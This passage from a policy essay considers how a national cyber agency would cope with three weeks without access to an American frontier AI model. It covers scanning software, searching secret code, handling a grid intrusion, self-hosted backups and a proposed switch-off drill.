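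The point about testing is stronger, since Britain's AI Security Institute got Mythos Preview early. Ilves wants Europe to build an equivalent, and the Commission plans one for 2027. But expertise doesn't guarantee access either, as the British institute reportedly found with Mythos 5.1. A European institute would be valuable even without early access, because it could test open models for hidden behaviour and measure how far models such as Large 4 lag behind the frontier in cyber capability.

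### Three jobs and three weeks without foreign access

Suppose the agency is scanning open-source software that the country's hospitals use, searching a ministry's secret source code for flaws, and reading the logs of a live intrusion into the power grid. It has access to an American frontier model and runs GLM-5.3 and Large 4 on its own servers. Then it loses access to the American model for three weeks, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June.

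| Job | Usual source | During the three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Scan public software | American frontier model, with the agency's own models as a second opinion | Continues with the agency's own models, which find fewer flaws |
| Search secret code | Both of the agency's own models | Continues unchanged |
| Investigate the intrusion | One of the agency's own models, with staff on call | Continues unchanged |

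The agency uses the American model to search public software because that code isn't secret and the hardest flaws to find require the strongest model. Suppose that model produces 40 credible reports a week and the agency's own models produce 20, roughly the ratio between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. If staff can check only 15 reports a week, losing access to the American model doesn't reduce the number they check, though they may miss some of the more serious flaws. If they can check 30, they check ten fewer each week, or 30 fewer over a three-week interruption. Most of the flaws they miss will still be there when access returns, and the delay is harmful only if an attacker finds them first.

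The secret code stays at home because both the code and the list of its flaws would help an enemy. As a result, all year round, the agency's own models will miss some flaws that the American one would find. If that risk is too high, the agency has to limit what an intruder could do with a missed flaw.

An interruption in access is most dangerous during an intrusion. If two serious intrusions occur each year at random times, the chance that at least one begins in a given three-week period is about 11 percent. The timing may not be random, because a political crisis could lead to both a cut-off and an attack, and an attacker could learn of the cut-off from the news and strike while defenders are without their best tools. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 suggests that a self-hosted model can do much of the investigation, provided the agency has tested it beforehand.

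An agency that had bought access and prepared no backup would fare much worse. All three jobs would stop at the same time, and its staff would have to choose a model, find hardware and connect the model to the logs while the intruder was still inside the grid.

If the agency rents its servers from an American cloud company, the US government could interrupt its self-hosted models as well. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, estimated that Europe imports nearly 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and technology. The speaker also described a shared government service that uses the French company Outscale for computing power and Mistral for AI. The Commission wants to open publicly funded European computing centres to this kind of defensive work, but this is the only action on models or computing in its plan that has no date.

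A cut-off can also reduce help from abroad. During the June suspension, American software makers lost Mythos 5, which they could have used to find flaws in products that Europeans also run. If a future order applied only to foreigners and the company could enforce it, American makers would keep searching and the agency would still receive their fixes.

The agency can find out in advance which of these problems it has by switching off its foreign access for a day every few months and seeing which work stops. The Blueprint's contingency measures could include such a drill for every organisation that gets a restricted model. Scanning would be slower that day, but the agency would learn whether anyone on the night shift knows how to start the model on its own servers.
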